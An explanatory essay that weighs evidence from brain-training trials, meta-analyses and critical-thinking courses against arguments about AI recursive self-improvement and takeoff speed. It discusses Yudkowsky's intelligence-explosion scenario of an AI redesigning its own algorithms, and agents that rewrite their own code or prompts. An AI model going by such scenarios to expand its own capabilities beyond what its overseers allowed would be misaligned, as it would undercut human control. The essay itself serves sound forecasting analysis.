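# What the far-transfer failures of cognitive training imply for AI self-improvement through reflection

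## What far transfer is and why it bears on self-improving AI

Transfer of learning is the effect that practice at one task has on performance at another. Psychologists have studied it since the early twentieth century, largely because schooling depends on it. Teachers hope that a pupil who learns to weigh evidence in history lessons will also weigh it when reading a newspaper. People who train a mental skill usually get better at the trained task and at closely related ones, but gains on less similar tasks are much harder to find.

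Far transfer bears on AI because some AI systems now improve partly by examining their own work, and some forecasts of very rapid AI progress depend on such systems getting steadily better at improving themselves. If working on their own thinking brings people only local gains, the same may be true of machines. That inference has several steps, and each can fail separately.

### Near and far transfer

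Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, define near transfer as skills carrying over between closely related domains, and far transfer as skills carrying over between domains that are only loosely related. If studying algebra made someone better at geometry, that would be near transfer, whereas an improvement in their Chinese would be far transfer.

Gobet and Sala think most cases are easy to classify as near or far transfer. For example, in a 2-back task, a common laboratory drill, a person watches a stream of letters or shapes and responds whenever the current one matches the one from two steps earlier. Getting better at the 3-back version afterwards is near transfer, and getting better at an IQ test is far transfer. Researchers disagree about cases in between, such as improvement on a different kind of memory test. Gobet and Sala mention a graded scheme that would call this "less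 near" transfer. The 2020 review *Controlling for Placebo Effects in Computerized Cognitive Training Studies* classifies comprehensive tests of working memory (the capacity to hold and use information over a few seconds) as far transfer, though its author knew of no official method for deciding.

Transfer distance also has more than one dimension. *A Special Issue Introduction* (Little and Bjork, 2026) describes Barnett and Ceci's taxonomy, in which a new task can differ from the practised one in subject matter, physical setting, elapsed time, purpose, social setting and modality (speech or writing, for example). A student who applies a physics principle in an exam but misses it in a workshop a year later has failed to transfer it across place, time and purpose, even though the subject is the same. AI results need the same care, because going from school mathematics to olympiad mathematics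 is a shorter step than going from mathematics to law, and benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks on which developers test models, seldom specify these distances.

### Effect sizes and control groups

To compare trials that used different tests, researchers convert the results into an effect size. The usual one, written *g*, is the difference between two groups' average scores in standard deviations, a standard deviation being a measure of how widely individual scores spread:

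*g* = (average of trained group − average of comparison group) / standard deviation

On an IQ test with a standard deviation of 15 points, a *g* of 0.2 is a difference of three points.

The comparison group matters as much as the arithmetic. People who spend weeks on a training programme may score higher because they expect to, or because experimenters gave them attention. Comparing them with a group that does nothing rules out neither explanation. An active control group does another plausible activity, so that expectation and attention are equal in both groups. Gobet and Sala say this activity must be mentally demanding, participants must believe that it works, and it should lack only the ingredient under test. For memory training, they suggest visual-search exercises that get harder as the player improves. One laboratory often had its control groups fill in questionnaires about their own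 lives, which does not meet these requirements.

AI experiments have an equivalent. A model that criticises and revises its answer uses more computation than a model that answers once, so a fair comparison lets the single-answer model use the same extra computation in some other way.

### Metacognition

Metacognition is monitoring and directing one's own thinking, such as checking work or choosing a strategy. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a loop in which monitoring produces a judgement about how the work is going and control acts on that judgement, for instance by switching strategy or moving effort elsewhere. A student who notices that she cannot recall a chapter and goes back to it is doing both. Monitoring can go wrong. Little and Bjork note that learners often overrate study methods that feel easy, and that what learners believe they know affects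 what they study next.

Metacognition matters to the argument because it looks like the most general skill there is. Checking one's work ought to help in both algebra and Chinese, so if any kind of practice could produce far transfer, we would expect metacognitive practice to do so. Liu and colleagues report that researchers have long disagreed about whether people have a single metacognitive capacity or a separate one for each subject.

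### How a language model can change

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes what is likely to come next. It does this using a very large set of numbers, called weights, which developers adjust repeatedly during training until the outputs are good. After training, the weights ordinarily stay fixed, so a conversation does not change them, even if the model seems to learn from it.

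This leaves two ways for a system built on such a model to improve. Developers, or an automated process, can train the weights further. Or the weights can stay fixed while the text and code around them, which engineers call the scaffold, change: the standing instructions, notes from earlier attempts, the programs the model can call, and the order of steps in which the system works. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) sorts self-improving agents (systems in which a model acts in steps, for example by running code) in much the same way, by whether the model, the memory, the tools or the workflow changes. Changing the scaffold is often more practical. A hospital, for example, can adjust it for one site or even one patient without retraining anything (*The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems*, 2026).

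Reflection here means that an AI system uses its own output, or a record of its attempts, to judge and change what it does next. It looks quite different in the two cases.

In methods that change the weights, the model writes many answers and a verifier judges whether each one is correct. The verifier can be a program, a proof checker, another model or the same model. Training on the approved answers then makes the model more likely to produce similar ones. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) lists this approach as one of the two main lines of work. The training produces no written lesson, but it changes the model's behavior somewhat, possibly also on tasks that were not in the training.

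Where the weights stay fixed, reflection consists of text or code. In the simplest version, the model drafts an answer, criticises it and rewrites it, but keeps nothing afterwards. In Reflexion, a 2023 method by Shinn and colleagues that *EvoSCM* (2026) summarises, the agent writes down what went wrong after a failure and stores the note to avoid repeating the mistake. More ambitious systems let an agent rewrite its own code, prompts or workflow, and keep the changes that raise its benchmark score. The underlying model stays the same in all of these, so improving the notes, prompts and code around it is more like giving a person a better checklist than a better brain.

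### The argument from human training

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and the dispute is over its speed. The wiki entry *AI Takeoff* defines a soft takeoff as one in which an AI improves itself over years or decades; those who expect a hard one think in weeks or hours. The argument for expecting something slower runs as follows:

1. People who practise general thinking skills improve locally, at what they practised and at things close to it.
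2. AI reflection is a process of the same kind.
3. So the gains from AI reflection will stay local and level off.
4. So takeoff will be slower than forecasts that rely on self-improvement say.

Premise 1 has the most evidence behind it, since Gobet and Sala put the far-transfer effect of cognitive training at zero. Even this evidence has a gap, because much of that training exercises capacities such as memory and attention, while an AI system that reviews its own reasoning does something closer to what a critical-thinking course teaches. Studies of such courses are therefore more relevant than studies of memory drills.

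Premise 2 is an analogy, and the word "metacognition" makes it seem stronger than it is. A survey by Liu and colleagues found that AI researchers often use the word for simple reflection on and revision of a model's outputs, which matches the psychological concept only loosely, so the shared term is no evidence that models have the same limits as people. But the survey also cites early work by Cacioli in which models' ability to tell their right answers from their wrong ones, relative to their accuracy, varied across subject areas, as we would expect if the analogy held.

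Premise 3 predicts that gains will stay local, which concerns where they show up, and that they will level off, which concerns the size of later gains. Evidence about transfer in people bears mainly on the first prediction.

Premise 4 follows only for forecasts in which reflection produces most of the improvement. People use "recursive self-improvement" much more broadly. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) applies the term to an AI that edits its own files, to one that builds an entirely new system, and to cases where humans still do almost all of the work or where the gains soon stop. An AI that runs experiments on its successor learns from the results, whereas a person who only reviews her own reasoning has no comparable feedback.

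Nathan Lambert reaches a similar conclusion without drawing on psychology. In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), he accepts that models already help to build better models, but expects the trend to look more linear than exponential in hindsight. He says a runaway loop must meet three conditions: models keep improving themselves and producing successors, each generation brings bigger improvements than the last, and the loop does not lose efficiency as it runs. He expects friction to prevent all three, because the research that agents can automate is too narrow, adding more agents in parallel brings diminishing returns, and humans decide who gets the computing power. One of his concerns is transfer, because he thinks it is a big leap from a model getting better at some things to it getting better at building models.

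### The opposing intuition

The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine that could outdo any person at every intellectual activity could also design better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion." Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Recursive Self-Improvement* (2008) gives a reason to think that human learning is a poor guide to how such an explosion would unfold.

Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, sorted the causes of any achievement into levels. The lowest is a concrete problem, such as building a bridge. The next two are knowledge, such as how gravity works, and metaknowledge, which is how to find things out, with science as the chief example. The cognitive level is above those and consists of the brain's own algorithms, which people use without being able to see them. The top level is whatever built the algorithms, which is natural selection for humans and programmers for an AI.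 He called this level "metacognitive", though psychologists use the word differently. In his scheme, a student who learns to check her reasoning gains metaknowledge, but her neural circuitry stays much the same.

Suppose someone asks an AI to write a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. This is an ordinary programming problem, except that the AI itself runs on such an algorithm. If the AI finds a better one, it can adopt it and use it for everything it does afterwards, including the next round of redesign. People have never redesigned their own brains this way; as Yudkowsky put it, "Inventing science is not rewriting your neural circuitry." If he is right, premise 2 fails, because everyone who took part in a training trial was working with a brain whose basic design did not change.

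The reply fits some kinds of AI better than others. Yudkowsky had in mind a system that understands its own algorithms well enough to redesign them. Nobody can yet read a large model's weights as a programmer reads source code, and an agent that rewrites its scaffold doesn't change the weights. Retraining does change them, but by trial and adjustment, and the system doesn't need to understand what has changed.

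Yudkowsky also did not think that recursion guarantees rapid progress. A compiler, which translates programs into a form the machine can run, may optimise its own code, speed up once and never improve again. EURISKO, an early AI program that modified some of its own rules for finding rules, gained from the changes for a while and then stopped improving. In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), published the next day, Yudkowsky concluded that a self-improving AI should either stall like these or improve very rapidly, and that a gradual takeoff would need an improbably exact rate of diminishing returns. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a blog post, recounts that his opponent in the debate, the economist Robin Hanson, expected a gradual takeoff like the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

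### Three questions about any gain

Suppose a system has reflected on its work and now scores higher. Both the argument and the reply conflate three questions about the improvement.

An improvement transfers if it carries over to other tasks, and whether it does may well depend on how the AI stores it. A note about a mistake in one program can help only where something similar comes up, while a change to the weights alters the model that handles every request, for better or worse.

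An improvement may not last. Little and Bjork stress that short-term performance and long-term retention often differ in people, so a way of studying can look better on an immediate test and lose its advantage after a delay. For a model, how long an improvement lasts depends partly on where it is stored. A correction made within a conversation is lost when the conversation ends, a note lasts as long as the system keeps and consults it, and later training can overwrite what earlier training put into the weights.

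The wiki entry *Recursive Self-Improvement* contrasts an agent that makes improvements at a steady rate with one that improves its ability to make improvements. Yudkowsky compares this to bonds. An investor who spends the interest each year earns the same amount every year, while one who uses it to buy more bonds earns interest on the interest. Buying a single bond out of one's salary does not count as recursive self-improvement, since nothing earned later goes back into earning power. In a later paper, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky identified the key issue as the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much additional thinking a system gains by using its thinking to improve its hardware or algorithms.

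The answers can differ for the same system. The self-optimising compiler compiles every program faster, so its gain is broad. The gain also lasts, but it does not compound. By contrast, a system that gets better only at writing the code that trains AI models would show no far transfer, yet each gain might help produce the next. The failure of far transfer in people would then be irrelevant, unless AI research is too varied for a narrow skill to advance it. Lambert thinks it is, arguing that agents do well at pushing up a single metric, while the best researchers make many ideas work together.

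## What brain-training trials found

The claim that practice improves people only at the task they practice and similar ones rests mostly on trials of brain training. This usually means computer exercises for memory, attention or speed, though researchers often also count chess, music lessons and video games. For a few years after 2008, one of these exercises seemed to improve people more broadly.

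### A memory task that seemed to raise intelligence

Jaeggi, Buschkuehl and colleagues reported in *Improving fluid intelligence with training on working memory* (2008) that training on a memory task had raised adults' fluid intelligence, the ability to reason and solve new problems without relying on earlier knowledge. They knew of no other training that had done this in adults, apart from practising the intelligence tests themselves.

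The task was the dual n-back, a harder relative of the 2-back drill. A square appears on a screen for half a second while a voice reads out a letter, and the next pair follows two and a half seconds later. The player responds whenever the square's position or the letter matches the one from *n* steps earlier. In a dual 3-back, this means keeping the last three positions and letters in mind, comparing each new pair with the oldest, then replacing the oldest with the newest. The program raises *n* when the player does well and lowers it after mistakes, so the task stays hard. Yong (2008), in *Single memory training task improves overall problem-solving intelligence*, traces the idea to a suggestion that reasoning and working memory have very similar limits. If so, raising one limit might raise the other.

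Jaeggi's team recruited 70 students and trained half of them for about 25 minutes a day, some for 8 days and others for 12, 17 or 19. Before and after, the students took a test in which they picked the piece that completes a pattern of shapes. The trained students gained more than the untrained ones, and those who trained longest gained most. Those who trained for only 8 days did not improve significantly. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity*, a later paper that includes a review of the evidence and an experiment, reports that training accounted for 7% of the variance in intelligence scores.

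Students who trained longer gained more, which was persuasive, as it would be in a drug trial. But the comparison students did nothing between the two tests, and students who had practiced hard for 19 days may well have expected more improvement, and tried harder on the second test, than those who had practiced for 8. The experimenters also couldn't tell how long the gain would last, as Jaeggi acknowledged in the University of Michigan's *Brain-training to improve memory boosts fluid intelligence* (2008).

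### The same task with a better comparison

Thompson, Waskom and colleagues (2013), in *Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence*, repeated the experiment with 58 young adults. They paired people by age, sex and score on Raven's matrices, a standard test of fluid intelligence, then randomly assigned one member of each pair to the dual n-back and the other to a tracking task. In the tracking task, the player follows four of twelve identical moving dots on a screen, and the dots speed up as the player improves. Twenty people trained on the n-back, 19 trained on tracking, and another 19, matched to the pairs, did no training.

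The two training groups had the same experience in most respects other than the task. Both did 20 sessions of about 40 minutes. The experimenters paid them the same, sent them encouraging weekly emails and told them that their task might make them smarter.

The n-back group improved from an average of 3.2 steps back to 5.1, almost exactly the improvement in the 2008 study. The tracking group's dots were moving about 1.7 times as fast by the end as at the start. But no group's average score on Raven's matrices rose. Out of 17, the n-back group went from 13.3 to 13.2, the tracking group from 13.6 to 13.3, and the untrained group from 13.3 to 12.7. The n-back training didn't even help with two other working-memory tests, in which people memorise letters while checking sums or sentences. People who came back six months later had kept most of their improvement on the task they had practised.

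In this trial, n-back performance rose a great deal, but scores on Raven's matrices stayed the same. Before training, people who were better at the n-back also tended to score higher on Raven's, with a correlation of 0.50, which explains why the idea that raising one score would raise the other was so attractive.

The trial also shows why a before-and-after comparison is not enough. All three groups, including the untrained one, scored about 1.6 points higher on vocabulary the second time, when they took a different edition of the test. Without a comparison group, an experimenter might have credited the n-back with improving people's vocabulary. The tracking group gained on a second matrix test, but no more than the untrained group, and the gain did not extend to Raven's. Thompson and colleagues attributed this gain to chance, which seems right given how many tests they ran.

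A trial of this size could easily have detected an effect as large as the one in 2008, about 0.65 standard deviations, though it could have missed a very small one. Other trials had similar results. *Dual N-Back Working Memory Training in Healthy Adults* (Lawlor-Savage and Goghari, 2016) compared five weeks of n-back training with processing-speed training in 57 adults aged 30 to 60, and found no gains in fluid intelligence, working memory or speed. Thompson and colleagues also describe a British experiment in which 11,430 people trained at home for six weeks and improved at every task they practised but at nothing else.

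### What the pooled trials show

Researchers look for small effects by combining trials in a meta-analysis, which averages the effect sizes and gives larger samples more weight. In *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, Sala and Gobet (2017) combined trials on children and young adolescents. They separated trials with an active control group, which did a substitute activity, from trials with a passive one, which did not.

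| Training and outcome | Effect against passive controls | Effect against active controls |
|---|---|---|
| Music lessons, far transfer | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Working-memory training, far transfer | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Working-memory training, other memory tasks | 0.46 | 0.44 |

When trained groups are compared with active controls, the far-transfer effects almost disappear, while the near-transfer effect barely changes. There were too few chess trials with active controls to make the same comparison. Chess players score about half a standard deviation higher than non-players on tests of cognitive ability, but that may be because abler people are more likely to take up chess and do well at it.

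Near transfer occurs in adults too, at least when researchers average over many trials. Syed, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *Examining Working Memory Training for Healthy Adults*, combined six meta-analyses and estimated that working memory improved by 0.335 standard deviations. The interventions included exercise and mindfulness as well as memory drills, and none worked significantly better than the others.

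The broadest result comes from a second-order meta-analysis, which pools other meta-analyses. Gobet and Sala summarise one that they and others published in 2019, covering 14 meta-analyses, 332 samples and 21,968 participants across near and far transfer. For far transfer, they list ten combinations of training and population, such as music lessons for children or action video games for adults. Before any correction, the average effects range from 0.04 to 0.19, with an overall average of 0.12, equivalent to just under two IQ points. When they count only trials with active controls and adjust for publication bias (favourable results being published more often), the ten averages range from −0.03 to 0.02 and the overall average is 0.00.

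They also asked whether some kinds of training work better than others. Averages will differ somewhat even if every programme has the same effect, just as ten people who each toss a fair coin a hundred times will get different numbers of heads. The calculation separates this chance variation, or sampling error, from real differences:

observed variance = true variance + variance from sampling error

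The variance among the ten uncorrected averages was 0.00129, less than the 0.00235 or so expected from sampling error alone, so the estimated true variance between types of training is zero. After the corrections, the observed variance was 0.00014, compared with an expected 0.00302.

Some of these zeros are better supported than others. The corrected figure for working-memory training in adults is based on 27 samples, compared with three for chess and four for video games in older people. The pool did not include courses that teach thinking strategies.

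### How a weak control group produces an effect

An average of 0.12 can arise even if training does nothing for reasoning. Suppose an experimenter tests a memory programme that has no effect on it:

1. Two matched groups take a reasoning test and get the same average score.
2. One group trains for several weeks while the other does nothing.
3. Everyone takes the test again. Both groups do a little better because they have seen such puzzles before, and this cancels out.
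4. The trained group also expects to do better, and concentrates harder. Say this adds 0.15 standard deviations. Gobet and Sala put such placebo effects in working-memory training at 0.15 to 0.20 at most.
5. The experimenter subtracts one group's average from the other's and reports a far-transfer effect of 0.15.

If the comparison group had spent those weeks on an equally demanding activity that it believed in, it would also have gained 0.15, and the difference would have been zero. If a meta-analyst pools equal numbers of both kinds of trial, the average difference is 0.075. Gobet and Sala estimate that publication bias adds another 0.05 to 0.10. The lower figure brings the total to 0.125, close to the average they found. The effect sizes are theirs, but the even split is hypothetical.

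Researchers in Padua ran more than ten studies of one memory programme for older adults and nearly always found medium to large effects, even on far transfer. The control groups in these studies often only filled in questionnaires. When other researchers tested the same programme against a control group that did a demanding visual-search exercise, they found a small near-transfer effect and no far transfer.

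Researchers disagree about how much the control group matters. Au and colleagues pooled earlier meta-analyses and found no meaningful difference between active and passive controls. Gobet and Sala object that some of those meta-analyses included the same studies, and that Au's team mixed near transfer, where the control group makes little difference, with far transfer. Their objection is reasonable, but there is other evidence that expectation does not fully explain the gains from training. Gobet and Sala themselves found no placebo effect in video-game training. An experiment by Vodyanyk and others found no substantial evidence that raised expectations produce gains on objective tests (cited in Nguyen, Murphy and colleagues, 2026, *A comparison of single-domain and multidomain executive functions cognitive training*).

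Far-transfer effects shrink against active controls, but it is less clear why. Extra attention from the experimenters, or a habit of working hard at puzzles, could raise scores just as expectation could. The cause matters less for the question of transfer, because a gain that any absorbing activity would also produce can't be credited to memory training.

### Whether the trials belong together

In *Improving Methodological Standards in Behavioral Interventions for Cognitive Enhancement* (Green, Bavelier and colleagues, 2019), forty-eight researchers led by Shawn Green objected to treating brain training as one subject. They compared the question "Does brain training work?" with "Do drugs work?" Drugs differ in chemistry and dose, and people take them for different conditions, so an average over all of them would be of little use to a doctor. Training programmes also vary enormously, from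 standard laboratory tasks to commercial video games and meditation-based exercises, and they have different purposes. Restoring what a 65-year-old has lost is a different goal from making a healthy 21-year-old faster. The researchers thought that even "working memory training" might be too broad a category, and that without common methodological standards nobody could easily compare results across studies. They did not try to settle whether any particular programme works.

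Gobet and Sala reply that researchers can test whether programmes differ in their effects. If they differed as drugs do, the average effects of music, chess and memory training would vary by more than sampling error can explain, and they don't. They attribute most of the disagreement between studies to the variation that small samples produce when training has no effect. Even when the true effect is zero, about one comparison in twenty will come out significantly positive by chance.

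This answers the comparison with drugs better than it answers the more modest objection that a category's average could hide one good programme among many useless ones, especially if few people have tested it. After correction, Gobet and Sala's figures still show some true variance in effects within two categories, music training for children and action video games for adults. For music, the spread is about 0.11 standard deviations around zero, so a particular course might have a small positive or negative effect. Someone who believes in a particular programme can therefore still ask for a test of it, but has to explain why it should work when similar programmes have not.

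Thompson and colleagues looked for people whose gains from training the average might hide, and did not find them. Those who improved most on the n-back gained no more on the other tests than those who improved least. Gobet and Sala also question the defence that training helps only some people. They point out that if the true average effect is zero and some people benefit, others must get worse, and there is no obvious reason why a memory game would damage anyone's reasoning.

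### New trials in older people

People whose abilities have begun to decline may have more to gain. *Cognitive transfer and durability of computerised cognitive training in older adults* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, October 2026) is a meta-analysis of eight randomised trials with 722 participants. The participants had mild cognitive impairment, which means they had measurable problems with memory or thinking but could still largely look after themselves. The researchers counted a test as far transfer if it measured general cognition or an ability the programme had not trained.

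At least twelve weeks after training ended, the far-transfer effect across five trials and 397 people was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.26 to 0.29. On an IQ scale, that interval runs from about four points worse to four points better, so a modest benefit or modest harm is still possible. Lasting near transfer was no better, at −0.07.

Immediately after training, the average far-transfer effect looked larger, at 0.23, but it falls to 0.00 when one trial is excluded. That trial compared training with health education, analysed only 50 of its 60 participants, and reported an effect of nearly two standard deviations. Luo and colleagues judged none of the eight trials to be at low risk of bias, and they warn against reading their result as proof that training has no lasting effect.

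Nguyen and colleagues' own trial is more encouraging. They divided 66 healthy people aged 60 and over into three groups of 22. One group played games that exercised working memory, another played a mixture that also exercised self-control and task switching, and the control group played number, word and picture puzzles. Everyone trained for nine hours over four weeks.

Both training groups improved at prospective memory, which means remembering to do something later, such as taking a pill at breakfast. The test was a computer board game in which each circuit represents a day with errands to remember. The mixed-games group went from completing 44% of the regular errands on time to 66%, the memory group from 44% to 62%, and the control group from 49% to 51%. But neither training group gained more than the controls on a test of fluid intelligence.

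Nguyen and colleagues call the result far transfer, but the tested task has a lot in common with the training. To remember an errand while moving around a board, a player has to keep an intention in mind and update it, which is much of what the memory games practise. Nguyen and colleagues themselves attribute the gain to routines that are built in training and carry over to tasks needing the same steps. Under the graded scheme that Gobet and Sala mention, the result might count as "less near" transfer.

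There are also reasons to wait for a larger trial. The groups were small, and the control puzzles, unlike the training games, did not adjust to the player. The experimenters did not repeat the memory test at the one-month follow-up, so nobody knows whether the gain lasted. Still, a programme that helped older people remember errands would be worth having even if it left their reasoning unchanged.

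### Fewer dementia diagnoses after twenty years

The most surprising recent result comes from ACTIVE, a large American trial of training for older adults. According to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Cognitive Speed Training Linked to Lower Dementia Incidence* (2026), investigators enrolled 2,802 people in 1998 and 1999 and randomly assigned them to training in memory, reasoning or speed of processing, or to an untrained control group. The training took up to ten sessions of 60 to 75 minutes over five or six weeks. The investigators also assigned half of the participants to up to four booster sessions, 11 and 35 months later.

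Coe and colleagues (2026) linked the trial's records to claims made to Medicare, the US public health insurance scheme for older people, and reported that people in the speed-training arm were less likely to be diagnosed with dementia over the following 20 years. According to EMJ's *20-Year Study* (2026), the analysis included 2,021 participants, and those who had speed training and completed at least one booster session had a hazard ratio of 0.75, meaning they were diagnosed at about three quarters of the control group's rate. The 95% confidence interval was 0.59 to 0.95, so the true reduction could be anywhere from 5% to about 40%. Speed training without boosters brought no significant reduction, and neither did memory or reasoning training.

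The passive control group is less of a problem here than in most trials. Expectations formed over a few weeks in 1998 seem unlikely to have affected a diagnosis in 2015, and the memory and reasoning groups, who also had regular sessions with trainers, did not show the benefit. The booster sessions raise more doubt. The trial offered them at random, but the result concerns people who completed at least one, and those who return one or three years later may be healthier or better organised than those who don't. The trial also tested three kinds of training, with boosters for only some people in each, so there were several chances for one group to stand out by luck.

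Even if speed training did cause the reduction, it may not have made people more able in general. NIH's *Cognitive speed training over weeks may delay the diagnosis of dementia* (2026) has a suitably careful title, because the outcome is a diagnosis in an insurance record. That diagnosis is recorded when someone's difficulties become serious enough to take them to a doctor and the doctor recognises them as dementia. Training might delay this by slowing the disease, or by helping with a particular skill that keeps people independent for longer. Neither would require them to reason better at 75 than they otherwise would have. In 2022, before the 20-year results, Gobet and Sala saw no compelling evidence that the trial had produced far transfer to cognitive tests or everyday skills. Green and colleagues' distinction between recovering a lost ability and improving a normal one applies here too,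 since delaying a decline is different from raising the level from which it starts.

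## Whether critical-thinking courses work outside the classroom

Critical-thinking courses are closer to AI reflection than brain training is, because they teach reasoning strategies instead of exercising a capacity such as memory. Students learn to ask what an argument assumes, whether the evidence supports the conclusion and what else might explain the evidence, and to check their own first answers the same way. *An Evaluative Review of Barriers to Critical Thinking* (Dwyer, 2023) defines critical thinking as a metacognitive process. The courses also have better results than brain training.

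Philosophers of education disagree about whether critical thinking is a skill that can exist apart from a subject. McPeck argued in 1981 that all thinking is about something, so a separate course in critical thinking makes no sense. Siegel thought that a student who learns to recognise a hasty generalisation can recognise one in any subject. If McPeck was right, students should improve only in the subjects where they practised.

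### Gains on standardised tests

In a 2015 meta-analysis, Abrami and colleagues collected 867 effect sizes, then set aside studies without a comparison group, results from home-made tests and some other weak evidence. The remaining 341 averaged 0.30, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd. The comparison students usually had conventional lessons, so they also spent the time in a classroom with a teacher. Most of the studies were not randomised, because researchers can seldom assign pupils to classes at random, but the randomised ones did not give significantly different results.

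The effects of these courses vary much more than those of brain-training programmes. Just under a quarter of the 341 effects were negative, and sampling error explains only about 28% of the variation. Students gained more when they had more discussion or worked on more realistic problems than the comparison group, and most when they had individual mentoring as well. The length of the teaching made no significant difference, which fits better with students picking up a few techniques that help on the test than with their slowly building up a general ability.

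The tests are quite narrow. *Neural Correlates of Belief-Bias Reasoning as Predictors of Critical Thinking* describes one, adapted from a standard American test, that has 34 multiple-choice questions on analysis, evaluation, deduction, induction and inference. A gain on a test like this may be near transfer. For example, students might spend a term finding the hidden assumptions in short arguments, and then take a test that requires them to do the same. The topics may be new, but the task and its purpose are the same, and students can see from the question what kind of thinking to do, which they can't when they read a newspaper article.

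Abrami's own figures fit this reading. The average effect was 0.40 on standardised tests of critical thinking about the course's subject and 0.30 on the general tests. The two averages come from different sets of studies, so the gap is only suggestive. Dwyer believes that critical thinking can be taught for use in any field, but notes that little research exists on what stops people from applying it in everyday life.

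Some evidence suggests that the courses also improve self-monitoring, the part of metacognition that matters most for self-correction. *Critical Thinking, Intelligence, and Unsubstantiated Beliefs* describes research in which explicit instruction raised students' scores on skills tests and helped them monitor their own performance more accurately, even after the researchers controlled for SAT scores.

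### Four years of college

*Does College Teach Critical Thinking?* (Huber and Kuncel, 2016) analysed 71 research reports published over 48 years, according to a summary by the American Educational Research Association (*Study Snapshot*, 2015). It estimated that four years of college take a student from the 50th percentile to the 72nd in critical thinking, a gain of nearly 0.6 standard deviations. But programmes that added instruction in general critical thinking brought no larger gain in the long run. Nursing students, whose programmes must develop critical thinking, gained no more than other students, even though a whole degree organised around critical thinking should help more than a single course if a single course helps.

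This is compatible with Abrami's result, because Abrami's team pooled tests of particular courses and teaching methods, while Huber and Kuncel looked at change over whole degrees. A course might give students a head start that fades, or that other students make up by writing essays and solving problems in their own subjects. Huber also pointed out that teaching critical thinking takes time away from reading, writing or mathematics.

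It is hard to tell how much of the 0.6, if any, is due to college. Scott Alexander complains in *College And Critical Thinking* that most studies of the question have no control group. Researchers test students when they arrive and again later, and the scores go up, but some students would have improved anyway as they grew older, took jobs and gained experience.

Alexander found two studies with better designs. In the first, researchers spent a year following 30 college students and 17 similar people who were not in college. Both groups improved, but the students improved more, by an effect size of 0.44. With only 17 people in the comparison group, the true figure could be much smaller or larger. The second study was bigger and compared full-time with part-time students. At four-year colleges, the full-time students gained more. This is what we would expect if college causes the improvement,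 though part-time students may differ from full-time ones in other ways. Alexander found no study that tested people again after they had left college, and he would bet that the advantage disappears.

Studies without a control group overstate how much college improves critical thinking because they count gains from maturation. But maturation does not explain why the special programmes add nothing, since it affects students equally whether or not they take one.

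### A statistical rule in unfamiliar subjects

Some experimenters have taught people one rule and then tested whether they applied it to problems from a subject the training didn't cover. The best-known work concerns the law of large numbers, the principle that a large sample is a more reliable guide than a small one. Someone who applies this principle will be slow to dismiss a new colleague after one bad meeting.

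*The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems* (Fong, Krantz and Nisbett, 1986) reported that brief laboratory sessions on the law of large numbers made people use statistical reasoning more often and more skillfully. *Transfer Learning in Humans* (2024), a review by the pseudonymous writer niplav, puts the effect in one group of 347 adults and high-school students at about 0.55 standard deviations.

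In 1991, Fong and Nisbett taught people the law of large numbers through example problems from one subject, then tested them on that subject or a different one, either immediately or two weeks later. On the immediate test, the training helped about as much in the new subject as in the old. After two weeks, people had kept all of the gain in the subject they had trained on. They had lost some of the gain in the other subject, but still did better there than people with no training. With only an immediate test, the training would have looked more general than it was.

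Ploger and Wilson (1991), in *Statistical Reasoning*, replied that even after the training, most college students did not apply the rule to the example problems. Both claims can be true. If training hypothetically raised the share of answers that used the rule from 20% to 40%, use of the rule would double, but most answers would still not use it.

Longer training can have a similar effect. *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning* (Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett, 1988) compared graduate students in law, medicine, psychology and chemistry. Training in psychology and medicine greatly improved statistical and methodological reasoning, including about everyday events, while training in chemistry did not. Psychologists and doctors constantly deal with variable people and imperfect comparisons, so they practise statistical and methodological rules that chemists, who work just as hard at difficult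 problems, need less.

### Training people to avoid reasoning biases

A group of Dutch researchers has tested whether students can learn to avoid well-known errors of reasoning. One such error is to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable. An example is the argument that roses are flowers because all flowers need water and roses need water. The conclusion is true, but it does not follow from the premises.

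Heijltjes, Van Gog and Paas (2014), in *Improving students' critical thinking*, divided 141 economics students into five groups. One group received neither explicit teaching about biases nor practice on reasoning problems, and another received only practice. The other three received both, two of them with prompts meant to make them think harder as they practised. Only the three groups that received explicit teaching improved, and the prompts did not increase the improvement.

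Heijltjes's dissertation, *Cultivating Critical Thinking* (2014), describes this experiment and two more. In the first two, students improved on the kinds of problem they had practised, but generally not on kinds the lesson had covered without practice. One of these experiments retested students after three weeks, and the gains had lasted. In the third, students improved only on the kinds of problem in their training. In one case, prompting students to explain their reasoning to themselves seemed to help with unpractised problems, but the benefit was gone three weeks later. Van Peppen, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2018) tested such prompts in *Effects of Self-explaining on Learning and Transfer of Critical Thinking Skills* and found no effect on transfer and sometimes worse performance on the practised problems.

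Heijltjes acknowledges that the designs always had students practise the same kinds of problem, so the unpractised kinds might simply have been harder to improve on. The tests were also multiple-choice, which shows whether students recognise the right answer but not whether they understand it.

In the third experiment, students who had been taught critical thinking reported more mental effort and less confidence on the untrained problems than before, but they did no better. They seem to have learned to distrust a quick answer without learning how to find a better one. Edward Glaser, who ran one of the first experiments on teaching critical thinking, reached a similar view in 1941. He thought the attitude of wanting evidence was the part most likely to carry over, while skill in reasoning was limited by what a person knew about the subject.

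Later results from the group are a little more favourable. In *Identifying obstacles to transfer of critical thinking skills* (2022), Van Peppen, van Gog and colleagues taught 196 students in a laboratory and 104 in a classroom. The students improved on the taught problems, on similar ones and, slightly, on more distant ones. Hints about which lesson applied, or reminders to recall it, made no significant difference, so the researchers suspect that students had trouble fitting the method to a new problem. However, every student received the teaching, so some of the improvement could have come from taking the test a second time.

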